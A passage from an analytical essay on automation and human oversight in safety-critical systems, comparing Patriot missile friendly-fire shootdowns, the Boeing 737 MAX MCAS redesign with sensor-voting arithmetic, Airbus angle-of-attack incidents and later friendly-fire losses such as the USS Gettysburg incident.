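In 1992, Hawley was working on another project for the air defense branch at Fort Bliss. He urged the people who developed the Patriot system and its training to be cautious about automatic mode, but "got nowhere". He then made his argument in a paper called "The Human Side of Automation". When the project ended late that year, he moved on to other work.

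By Hawley's account, he gave the paper about 12 years later to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists said the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. The paper summarized general research on people and automation, so it could not have predicted the missing Mode 1 codes or the order to bring the launchers to ready. But Hawley did warn the Army in it that crews would trust automation too much and struggle to intervene when it failed.

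In his 2007 review, Hawley writes that specialists in his own field failed to raise a "red flag" when human problems appeared in Patriot's test results. In test reports, these problems were often dismissed as isolated training issues for someone to solve later, and most were never solved. The specialists also ignored well-known accidents with other automated systems, including one in 1988 when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.

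The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's known errors in classifying tracks. According to Hawley, the Army never tested this assumption. Boeing did test pilots in a simulator, but it made the test too easy.

### Rare errors in a crowded sky

Even a very reliable classifier makes mistakes if it has enough opportunities. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If each of about 60 Patriot fire units had seen each of the 41,000 coalition flights once, there would have been 2.46 million encounters. The actual number was lower because most flights were out of range of most units, but a radar checks the same aircraft many times, and each check is another chance for error.

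The actual error rate is not public, so the rates in the table are assumptions. An error here means a mistake serious enough to lead to a launch. The last column counts the nine engagements of real missiles as correct.

| Assumed errors per encounter | Expected false launches | Chance of at least one | False share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 24.6 | nearly 100% | 73% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% | 21% |
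| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% | 3% |

A system that makes one wrong decision in a million would therefore be expected to fire on friendly aircraft two or three times in a war like this one, which is close to the two shootdowns that occurred. If only a tenth of the possible encounters took place, two false launches correspond to an error rate of about 1 in 120,000, which still sounds very low.

Ordinary testing cannot establish rates like these. If a battery tracks 3,000 friendly aircraft in exercises without a false launch, a statistician can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million encounters without an error. The Army's tests had also turned up misclassifications, so the Army had no reason to assume such a low rate.

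The calculation is too simple because it treats errors as independent, when they can come in clusters. An aircraft with a dead transponder has the same fault at every battery it passes, and a badly planned approach path can make one jet after another look like a missile. Crews in Kuwait also saw many more false missiles than they fired at. People and procedures stopped most of the errors, so the software's classification error rate must have been much higher than the rate of false launches.

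Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes, but that share also depends on how many real missiles there are. It could have been very different even if the software had been just as accurate. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles that Patriot had to engage, while the coalition flew just as much and Patriot made the same two mistakes, about 1 percent of the engagements would have been mistakes. If Iraq had fired none, the share would have been 100 percent.

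When a detector's target is rare, false alarms can make up a large share of its alarms even if it seldom makes a mistake. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. In Iraq, friendly aircraft made more than 4,500 flights for each missile that Patriot engaged. A crew has good reason to believe a missile symbol during a heavy attack, but less reason on a night when hundreds of friendly aircraft are flying and few missiles are coming. Patriot's display looked the same in both cases.

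The 18 percent figure is also imprecise because it comes from so few engagements. One fewer shootdown would have made it 10 percent, and one more would have made it 25 percent. Hawley reports that the Army found the rate unacceptable, and that judgment hardly depends on which of these figures is closest to Patriot's long-run average.

### Two different misjudgments

Boeing's method could have produced the right answer, because it accounted for how many hours an aircraft flies and would have ruled out relying on a single sensor if Boeing had rated the failure as hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing underrated the severity because it assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly, and it kept the rating when it gave MCAS more power.

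The Army misjudged the conditions in which it would use Patriot. The system's protocol was built for heavy missile attacks, and the conditions over Iraq were enough to make it more dangerous to friendly forces, even without a software change. A review that looked only for changes in the equipment would therefore have missed the problem.

The Army would also have found it harder than Boeing to calculate whether the risk was worth taking. An airliner's flying hours are fairly predictable, but nobody could know beforehand how many missiles Iraq would fire. The Army could still have done the calculation for both a light and a heavy attack. By the time of the invasion, it knew that the coalition would control the air and fly constantly, which was enough to show that a mistaken launch was a serious possibility.

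Both organizations also relied on operators as a safeguard without knowing how often they would fail. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that pilots would fail one time in a hundred, but two of the three crews known to have faced a false MCAS activation by March 2019 crashed.

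## The changes to the 737 MAX and the limits of adding sensors

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months before letting it fly again in November 2020. By then, it no longer accepted a design that relied on pilots to react quickly to a false MCAS command. In the summary of its review, the FAA required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

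Boeing kept MCAS, which the aircraft still needed to meet the handling rules. It also kept the angles of attack (AOA) at which MCAS normally activates, but changed most of the other conditions governing its operation.

### The redesigned MCAS

The binding terms are in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). The rule below combines that order with the FAA's summary.

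```
IF   the two AOA readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time
THEN shut down MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System for the flight
     and light SPEED TRIM FAIL

IF   flaps up, autopilot off
AND  AOA then rises from below threshold(Mach) to above it
THEN move the stabilizer nose-down, by at most 2.5 degrees in total
     but stop at any position the column could not overcome

IF   a pilot uses the electric trim switches
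THEN pause, but do not rearm

IF   AOA falls well below the threshold
THEN undo the movement made since the pilot's last trim input
     and rearm
```

Comparing the two vanes lets the computers catch a large error before MCAS acts on it. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and by up to 59 on the Ethiopian one, so the computers would have shut MCAS down on all three flights. Boeing set the limit at 5.5 degrees because two healthy vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage can briefly disagree in normal flight. A smaller limit would shut down a working system more often, while a larger one would let bigger errors through. One member of the public pointed out to the FAA that a vane reading 5 degrees too high can still mislead MCAS, but the FAA had tested offsets of this size and found the aircraft safe.

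MCAS now also requires the AOA to rise past the threshold after the flaps are up. On all three flights, the left vane was already reading far too high when the crew retracted the flaps. This condition alone would probably have kept MCAS from starting, unless the false reading had dipped below the threshold and risen again.

If the redesigned MCAS did start, the pilots' trim switches would no longer rearm it. On Lion Air 610, this rearming let MCAS activate repeatedly, which wore down the crew. In the flight's last minutes, MCAS ran for about 120 seconds in total, enough to move the stabilizer some 32 degrees, almost twice its whole range, and the pilots had to keep reversing it. The redesigned MCAS could have moved the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees for as long as the angle-of-attack reading stayed high.

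The limit on the stabilizer's position keeps an unwanted movement from causing a loss of control. Unlike the old limit, which applied only to each command, it leaves the pilots enough elevator movement to control the nose with the column alone and keeps the trim wheel light enough to turn by hand. The FAA measured the wheel forces in flight tests, with the aircraft further out of trim than the new software allows, and compared them with the strength of a range of men and women.

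Boeing also made the two flight control computers monitor each other's stabilizer commands. While reviewing MCAS, Boeing and the FAA had found an extremely unlikely computer fault that could also move the stabilizer and required a quick response from the crew. The monitor stops the faulty command without waiting for the pilots. It would not have helped on the accident flights, where the computers worked as designed.

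The other changes concerned maintenance, alerts and training.

| Change | Link in the accident chain |
|---|---|
| The repair manual requires an independent final check for a constant error in the sensor | The repair shop had released a miscalibrated sensor |
| Airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft with a fixture before it returned to service | Nobody had caught the error after installation |
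| The AOA DISAGREE alert works on every aircraft | The crews had no direct sign that the vanes disagreed |
| Boeing added or revised eight checklists | The crews faced several alerts that suggested different responses |
| Every MAX pilot trains on the ground and in a full flight simulator | The crews had never practiced for this failure |

Boeing now had to accept the simulator training it had tried to avoid. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the training and checklists with airline pilots of varied experience. This was a better test than Boeing's original simulator sessions with its own pilots.

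The FAA received about 230 submissions on its draft order and turned down several requests to give pilots more control. Some commenters wanted to restore pilots' ability to interrupt nose-down trim at any time by pulling back on the column, but the FAA answered that MCAS could not work that way.

Others wanted the two cutout switches to have separate functions again. On earlier 737s, one switch cut off automatic trim commands and the other cut off the pilots' own, so a crew could stop the automation and keep electric trim, which is what the Ethiopian crew needed. On the MAX, either switch cuts off both. The FAA saw no need to change this, because the new software shuts MCAS down by itself and leaves the pilots' trim switches working. That reasoning holds for failures the software detects, but if it misses one, a crew that uses the cutout switches still loses electric trim.

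### Why MCAS can do without a third sensor

The British Airline Pilots Association and relatives of the people killed on Ethiopian 302 asked for at least three AOA values, so the computers could discard one that disagreed with the others and MCAS could keep working.

The FAA replied that MCAS does not have to keep working after a single failure. That requirement applies only to systems an aircraft needs to fly safely. Without MCAS, a pilot who reaches a high angle of attack can still push the column forward to lower the nose.

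This argument depends on how the aircraft behaves near a stall without MCAS, which JATR had left unresolved in 2019. Boeing and the FAA later ran extensive tests and concluded that the stall characteristics comply with the rules both with and without MCAS. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also flew the aircraft, and its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes the effect of MCAS as limited but necessary for full compliance, while confirming that the aircraft stays stable without it.

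If the air data unit rejects one vane because of an electrical fault, MCAS still relies on the other alone for the rest of the flight. If a bird then broke that vane, MCAS could activate falsely. The FAA considered this combination extremely improbable, and its pilots found that they could control the single activation that would follow.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that on any flight a sensor has a probability q of falsely indicating a dangerous angle, and the same probability of failing to indicate one when the angle really is dangerous. If the sensors fail independently, the chances of an error are as follows.

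| Rule for triggering | False trigger | Missed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | q | q |
| Two sensors that must agree | q² | 2q − q² |
| Two out of three sensors | 3q² − 2q³ | 3q² − 2q³ |

If each sensor fails with probability q and two sensors must agree, a false trigger requires both to fail, which has probability q². But a failure in either sensor can block a real trigger, so the chance of missing one is nearly twice that with a single sensor. With three sensors and a majority vote, an error requires two to fail. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is roughly 3q² for both false and missed triggers.

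Suppose q is one in 1,000, which is much worse than for a real AOA sensor but easy to calculate with. In a million flights, one sensor would cause 1,000 false triggers, two sensors that must agree would cause one, and two-out-of-three voting would cause three. In a million cases of real danger, one sensor would miss 1,000, two sensors that must agree would miss 1,999, and two-out-of-three voting would miss three.

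A third sensor would therefore make missed triggers far rarer but false ones slightly more common. This is a bad trade-off for MCAS, because false triggers led to two crashes, while a missed trigger means the control column feels lighter in a maneuver that airline pilots hardly ever fly. The arithmetic supports the FAA's decision to accept two sensors. The redesigned MCAS is unavailable a little more often than the formula implies, because a falsely high reading also makes the vanes disagree, which shuts the system down.

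The choice would be different for a system that pilots rely on to prevent a stall. They would want it to keep working after one sensor fails, and two-out-of-three voting allows that.

### When sensors fail together

These results depend on the sensors failing independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause, such as a flock of birds or a software bug, disables several parts at once.

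Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of sensor failures come from a cause that affects every sensor in the same way. If q is still one in 1,000, a shared failure occurs on 50 flights in a million, and no voting rule can remove it.

| Rule for triggering | False triggers per million flights, all failures independent | False triggers, 5% shared | Missed triggers per million real dangers, all failures independent | Missed triggers, 5% shared |
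|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two that must agree | 1 | 51 | 1,999 | 1,949 |
| Two out of three | 3 | 53 | 3 | 53 |

The second sensor now makes false triggers about 20 times rarer, but it would make them 1,000 times rarer if the sensors failed independently. Even a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind could not bring false triggers below 50.

Common failures can affect certification just as much. If each sensor fails once in 200,000 flight hours, as assumed earlier, and 5 percent of those failures affect both sensors, both will read falsely high about once in 4 million hours. If the failures were independent, this would happen about once in 40 billion hours. Once in 4 million hours is rare enough for a failure rated "major" but too frequent for one rated "hazardous".

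The limits on MCAS's movement protect the aircraft even when comparing the sensors fails to. If both vanes fail in the same way, the comparison can miss the fault, and MCAS would then activate. But it would activate only once for each high reading, and the pilots could overcome the movement with the column, whatever had made the vanes fail.

EASA found another common cause of failure in the aircraft's wiring. Some of the wires carrying commands and power to the stabilizer ran in the same bundle, and damage to that bundle could have made the stabilizer keep moving without a command. None of the checks on angle-of-attack data would have prevented this. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service.

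### Three Airbus flights

The Airbus A320 and A330 families have three AOA sensors. Their flight computers use the readings to prevent stalls by limiting how far the pilot can raise the nose and lowering it if necessary. Three incidents show how this arrangement can fail.

On 27 November 2008, an XL Airways Germany A320 took off from Perpignan, France, as flight 888T for checks before the airline returned it to its owner. Maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly covering its three AOA sensors, and water got into at least two of them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet, the BEA found, and the pilots did not notice.

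The crew later slowed the aircraft at a fairly low altitude to check that its stall protection would act. The two frozen sensors still showed similar angles that did not indicate a stall. The third was moving correctly, but the computers disregarded it because the other two agreed. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* reports that the crew kept slowing down when the protection did not respond at the expected speed. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board, according to AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010).

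This was a missed trigger. If each sensor froze independently once in 1,000 flights, two would freeze on the same flight about three times in a million. But the rinse had put water into both sensors, and it froze in the cold at altitude, so a double failure was far more likely on this flight. The third sensor alone would have given the computers the right angle. The BEA also attributed the accident to how the crew improvised the test, since they would have had more time to recover at a greater height.

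Six years later, the same kind of failure caused a false trigger. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, was climbing on its way from Bilbao to Munich when two AOA sensors froze at nearly the same angle. The computers again rejected the third. The frozen reading was harmless at first, but the angle at which this aircraft's protection acts decreases as the Mach number rises. During the climb, that limit dropped below the frozen reading, and the computers put the nose down.

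The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute and lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots leveled off. They had to hold the sidestick back to stay level. After consulting engineers on the ground, they switched off one of the air data units, which disabled the stall protection and returned full control to them. They landed safely in Munich. Like the crew of the Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018, they worked out how to disable the function, and they had time to do so because they were at about 31,000 feet.

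MCAS's activation threshold also varies with the Mach number, so two vanes frozen at the same angle might activate MCAS in much the same way. At high Mach numbers, however, MCAS can move the stabilizer by only 0.65 degrees.

On Qantas flight 72, by contrast, only one source of data was faulty. On 7 October 2008, the A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief, false spikes in its AOA data. The other two units were working, so a majority vote at each moment would have rejected every spike.

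The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the flight computers normally used the average of two AOA values and checked both against the middle value of all three. When a spike appeared, the computers used the last good values for 1.2 seconds, then went back to current ones. A single spike would be over by then, but if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it as valid data.

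This happened twice within three minutes, and both times the computers pushed the nose down. The first movement threw people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew members were injured. The investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

The filter on Qantas 72 had handled ordinary spikes for years and failed only when faulty data arrived with particular timing. Extra sensors would not have prevented this, because the computers all processed the readings the same way. The redesigned MCAS also has to handle signals that change over time, since the computers shut it down only after the vanes have disagreed for a set period. Boeing added a "middle-value select" step to guard against an oscillating signal. The FAA tested the software with such a signal and found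 it safe, but Qantas 72 shows how hard it is to test every possible pattern.

### The enhanced angle-of-attack system

The 2020 redesign kept a false angle-of-attack reading from moving the stabilizer, but a broken vane could still trigger the stall warning that shakes one pilot's control column and corrupt the speed and altitude displayed on that side. In simulator tests, EASA found that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed placed an excessive workload on crews. EASA revised the procedure to let crews silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA decided against this, partly because not every pilot could conveniently reach the breakers from a normal seated position.

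EASA also asked Boeing to consider a third AOA sensor. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing decided against it after a feasibility study, and EASA accepted that the 737's old architecture of independent computers would have made adding one a major engineering task. EASA agreed to better monitoring of the two existing vanes, which it considered "more robust", although it acknowledged that some speed-trim functions might be lost after a failure.

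The angle-of-attack (AOA) system retrofitted to the 737 MAX consists of five software monitors that check the two physical vanes, but press reports have often made it sound like a third sensor. Patrick Ky, EASA's director, spoke of a "synthetic sensor" in AIN's *EASA Chief Expresses Satisfaction with 737 Max Changes* (2020), and Broderick (2023), in *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, called the system "a third source of AOA data".

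Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains three of the monitors. As the aircraft lifts its nose at take-off, a vane should briefly turn to a high angle. Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should return to near zero. If a vane suddenly jumps to a very high angle while its heater stops drawing current, something has probably struck it. When a reading fails one of these checks, the software blocks it or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see AOA FAIL and which side the faulty vane is on.

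The monitors compare each vane with how a working vane should behave, so they can identify which one is wrong, and could reject both if both behaved strangely. The Lion Air sensor should have failed the check after take-off, because it would have read about 21 degrees instead of near zero. The Ethiopian sensor's reading jumped just as its heater current stopped, which matches the third check whatever the cause. None of these three checks would obviously catch two vanes that froze at a normal angle during a climb, as on the Lufthansa flight, though the other two monitors might.

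Boeing searched several million flight records from the 737 NG and MAX and says the new monitors would have caught every AOA sensor failure it found. This is encouraging, but if the engineers designed the monitors with some of these failures in mind, the result is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure. It also does not show how often the monitors would reject a healthy sensor. Boeing's pilots tested the system by simulating faults in flight, and deputy chief pilot Bill Quashnock said the monitors gave the correct indications each time.

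Pilots also get a switch to turn off a false stall warning, as Canada's regulator had demanded. Silencing the warning makes the checklist easier to read and follow, and the switch is easier to reach than a circuit breaker. But a confused pilot can also use it to silence a genuine warning, so its value depends on the AOA FAIL message being right.

In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring the improvements. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) lists the law's requirements: an enhanced AOA system and a means to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents. The deadlines are counted from the certification of the MAX 10, the largest model. Boeing must pay for the changes, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

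The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 (CAPA, *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026). From October 2027, any newly built MAX must have the improvements before the FAA issues its first airworthiness certificate. Airlines must update their existing aircraft by October 2029, according to AVweb.

In early 2021, Boeing proposed to develop the enhanced system within two years. It took more than five, and the last aircraft may not have it until more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash. A broken vane on a MAX can no longer set off repeated nose-down commands, but until the airline installs the enhanced system, the pilots may still have to fly with a shaking control column and two sets of instruments that disagree.

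## The changes to Patriot and later friendly-fire losses

The first change to Patriot was a new firing rule, not new equipment, and it came before the Iraq war had ended. Patriot units fight under the control of the Air Force. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defense, so a battery needed specific permission for every shot. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Patriot did not have to stop any more Iraqi missiles, so the restriction did the coalition no harm. A similar rule was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

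The redesigned MCAS shuts itself down when its two sensors disagree, and an airliner flies safely without it. The Air Force's order protected friendly aircraft in much the same way, but troops who depend on a Patriot battery lose their defense if permission to fire comes too late. A better fix had to reduce mistaken launches without preventing launches against real threats.

### What the Defense Science Board recommended

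From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance. It asked for repairs to IFF, better information sharing between air defense systems, and more control for the operators. It also proposed safe return corridors, strips of airspace where batteries expect friendly aircraft. Each measure would have addressed a problem from 2003 but had a limit.

| Recommendation | How it might have helped in 2003 | Its limit |
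|---|---|---|
| Repair Mode 4 of IFF | More friendly aircraft would have answered | A transponder without power still cannot answer |
| Create return corridors | The Tornado's descent would have looked normal to the battery | Damaged or diverted aircraft may have to leave the corridor |
| Share one picture of the airspace | Crews could have checked a suspicious track against outside information | It depends on working data links |
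| Give operators more control | Crews could have examined a track before a launch | They need time, and a reason to doubt the display |

The Tornado had followed a published approach, so a corridor would have protected it only if the battery's crew knew the route and took it into account.

The board expected the problem to get harder because Patriot would probably have to fight aircraft and missiles at the same time in future wars. In Iraq, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, so a crew that recognized a track as an aircraft could leave it alone. In those future wars, a crew would also have to work out whose aircraft it was, which would make IFF and the shared picture more important.

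The Army planned to gradually turn Patriot into a new system, the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), by about 2015. Each MEADS battery would have three radars covering all directions and better links to other systems. The board warned that the change would be difficult and that the Army had to keep improving Patriot in the meantime. The advice was sensible, since the Army was still testing Patriot software upgrades when Hawley wrote in 2017.

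The board also heard a briefing on Mode 5 of IFF, which was then in development and would depend just as much on a working transponder.

According to Hawley, perhaps the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right. The Army added oversight to the chain of command for engagements and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors began teaching crews to query the system for evidence for or against its classification of a track.

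### Tests with too few friendly aircraft

To find out whether these changes worked, the Army had to test Patriot with many friendly aircraft in the air. The Army carried out five flight tests between November 2004 and November 2005, according to the Pentagon test office's 2005 review, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*. Patriot hit its targets in the first three tests and missed in the last two. In one of the failures, the battery fired an extra interceptor after a false indication that a launch had failed, and all three interceptors missed.

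The targets in all five tests represented ballistic missiles. The tests could therefore reveal failures to engage a target and faulty interceptors, but they provided almost no evidence about whether Patriot would avoid firing on a friendly jet.

More than two years after the shootdowns, the test office was still asking the Army for equipment and exercises that could show whether the repairs had worked. It wrote that evaluating a whole battalion required simulators that feed artificial targets into real Patriot equipment, in realistic numbers and "including friendly aircraft". It asked the Army to field one or two more of these simulators as soon as possible, and to test Patriot during joint exercises with many types of aircraft.

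A simulator can present thousands of returning jets, some with dead transponders, without endangering anyone, but engineers have to think of a failure before they can simulate it. In 2003 Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false missile tracks that crews were seeing in Kuwait.

A test in 2006 still produced many simulated friendly-fire losses. Hawley wrote in 2017 that such incidents continued to occur in operational tests of new software, particularly when a test departed from its script and crews met a situation they had not trained for. He did not say how often this happened, so it is unclear from his account whether the incidents had become rarer.

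### Retraining the crews

Hawley led the Army's internal work on making Patriot crews more vigilant. He thought rote drills had made the crews as "brittle" as the software.

He wanted crews to get long, hands-on practice with "tough cases" that stretched their understanding of the system. One exercise might show a crew several tracks labeled as missiles, one of them actually a descending jet with a broken transponder. Instructors would grade the crew on how it tested each label, not just on how fast it fired. Crews would learn from such cases when to trust Patriot and when to check it.

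The Army adopted the content of this advice more readily than the method. It added new scenarios to its old courses but did not substantially lengthen the training, and by 2017 it had not implemented the new approaches that specialists had recommended. Its personnel system also kept moving soldiers out of the control station before they became proficient. This turnover may have mattered more than any gap in the courses, because a crew cannot gain experience with unusual tracks if its members soon leave.

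Hawley had become less confident that training could solve the problem. He wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system. More simulator sessions help only partly, because the extreme situations where people most need to intervene are also the hardest to rehearse. He thought mistakes like those of 2003 could happen again, and called them "normal accidents", sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a system's complexity makes inevitable.

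This seems a little too pessimistic given another part of his argument. Hawley pointed to organizations that do dangerous, complicated work with few accidents, such as nuclear submarines, air traffic control centers and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their members stay wary and try to catch small errors before they grow. He thought Patriot units still fell short of this, which implies that better organization could make accidents rarer even if it could not rule them out.

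### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a jet from one of those carriers, USS *Harry S. Truman*, which it was escorting in the Red Sea. The Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships there with drones and missiles. The cruiser used Aegis, a naval system that connects radars, computers and weapons, and its captain decided to fire. The incident is therefore evidence about whether human control prevents friendly fire, though not about Patriot's software.

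The carrier's aircraft had attacked targets in Yemen on 21 December, and the Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Later, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but several were still in the air.

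The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the cruiser's combat information center while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. Two F/A-18s appeared on their screens as "unknown", and they mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*, 2025).

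The cruiser fired two missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 UTC. The crew of the first jet saw one rise and thought it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Only an order given within seconds could have prevented the second launch, but the delay was still dangerous because the cruiser had also targeted a third jet.

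The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The findings below come from Air Force Times, TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and the Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025).

| Type of failure | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Equipment | IFF sometimes showed old data or omitted Mode 5 replies; Link 16, the network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening; the radar aircraft overhead had radar problems |
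| Training and organization | The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and took no part in planning the strike; crew members did not properly report the equipment faults |
| Decision | The captain fired although the information available as a whole pointed to friendly aircraft, and his crew did not challenge him forcefully enough |

The equipment failures explain why the jets were not labeled as friendly, but they do not fully explain why the cruiser fired. The Navy found the same IFF software problem on other ships, and more than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the fighting. A fault that widespread can make mistakes more likely everywhere, but something else must explain why one ship fired two mistaken shots within about a minute.

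The most damaging failure may have been that the new shift did not know about the IFF fault. A missing reply suggests an enemy only if the operator believes the IFF works. A short warning at the change of shift would have made the "unknown" label much less alarming, even without repairing the equipment.

Investigators blamed the captain most heavily. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes their conclusion that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and reports that they also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. But they accepted that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team had been unable to help him regain it. He could not use information he had not received, but he was responsible for how well his crew passed it on, which makes the criticism fairer than if he had merely misread a display. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted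 that he too had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and limited practice.

The *Gettysburg* incident repeated the first two shortfalls that the Defense Science Board had found in Iraq, unreliable IFF and a poor shared picture of the airspace. The third was absent, because the captain already had the authority over each shot that the board wanted Patriot's operators to have, and his crew, not the software, changed the classification from "unknown" to "missile". Requiring a person to approve a launch is a weak safeguard if that person has only the same incomplete information.

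TWZ reports that since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The Navy has therefore treated the loss as a problem with its equipment and training as well as with one captain's judgment.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026 (still 1 March in Washington), three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. US Central Command confirmed the same day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. The statement did not name the weapon, and "air defenses" can mean fighters as well as missile batteries.

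Early suspicion fell on Patriot, which Kuwait operates. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* said the consensus blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot, but acknowledged a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. The Journal cited three people familiar with initial reports. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cited people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* described a single jet that may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

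Several reports agree, but they may not be independent, since their anonymous sources may have read the same initial assessment. There is also some physical evidence. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, TWZ thought the damage to one aircraft was consistent with an air-to-air missile. Later video suggested that the attacker had been close enough to see the F-15Es, which TWZ found bizarre and still could not explain in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*. In June, Aydogan's *US F-15E pilot shot down above Iran had survived earlier downing* (2026) relayed another report, based on current and former Air Force officials, that also named an F/A-18.

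An Iranian explanation appeared the same month. Janes reports that three Iranian pilots claimed on state television that they had bombed Camp Buehring in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5s, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into attacking the Americans. Central Command had mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft, so part of the story is plausible. But the pilots had an obvious reason to take credit, and they said their raid took place on the second day of the war, while the F-15Es went down on the morning of the third.

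A Kuwaiti fighter is therefore the more likely cause, but neither government appears to have published the investigation's findings by early December 2026. The losses should not count as a Patriot failure. If a fighter pilot fired, the losses are also a poor example of the dangers of automated weapons, at least until investigators establish what he saw on his instruments and heard from his controllers.

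### Judging the repairs

The two later incidents provide little direct evidence about Patriot, because *Gettysburg* was using another system and a fighter probably shot down the F-15Es. But the *Gettysburg* incident shows that the US military had not solved the wider problems of identification and shared information by 2024. This makes it harder to believe that changes to Patriot alone would protect friendly aircraft.

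A rate of mistakes would be more informative than a list of them, but calculating one requires the number of friendly flights that came within range unharmed. Armed forces rarely publish that number, though the published total of coalition flights in 2003 is a rough substitute. Air Force Times reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack the Navy in the Red Sea since October 2023, which indicates how often crews faced real threats but not how many friendly aircraft they correctly left alone.

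A war in which Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft would be only limited evidence that the repairs worked. Suppose that the unrepaired system would destroy an average of two friendly aircraft in a war like that of 2003, and that the mistakes are independent. It would still have about a 14 percent chance of destroying none. If the repairs had cut the rate of mistakes to a tenth, the chance would be about 82 percent. A clean record would therefore favor the repaired system by a factor of about six, which is not conclusive. The Air Force's control over Patriot's shots also complicates the comparison, since fewer mistakes might mean only that batteries had fewer opportunities to fire.

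Counting only friendly losses also leaves out the attacks that air defenses fail to stop. On 1 March 2026, the day before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian drone got past the defenses at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers, according to a US Army investigation reported in Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). A battery that never fires will never shoot down a friendly aircraft, so any test of the repairs to Patriot also has to count the missiles and drones it lets through.

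## When automatic action does better than human judgment

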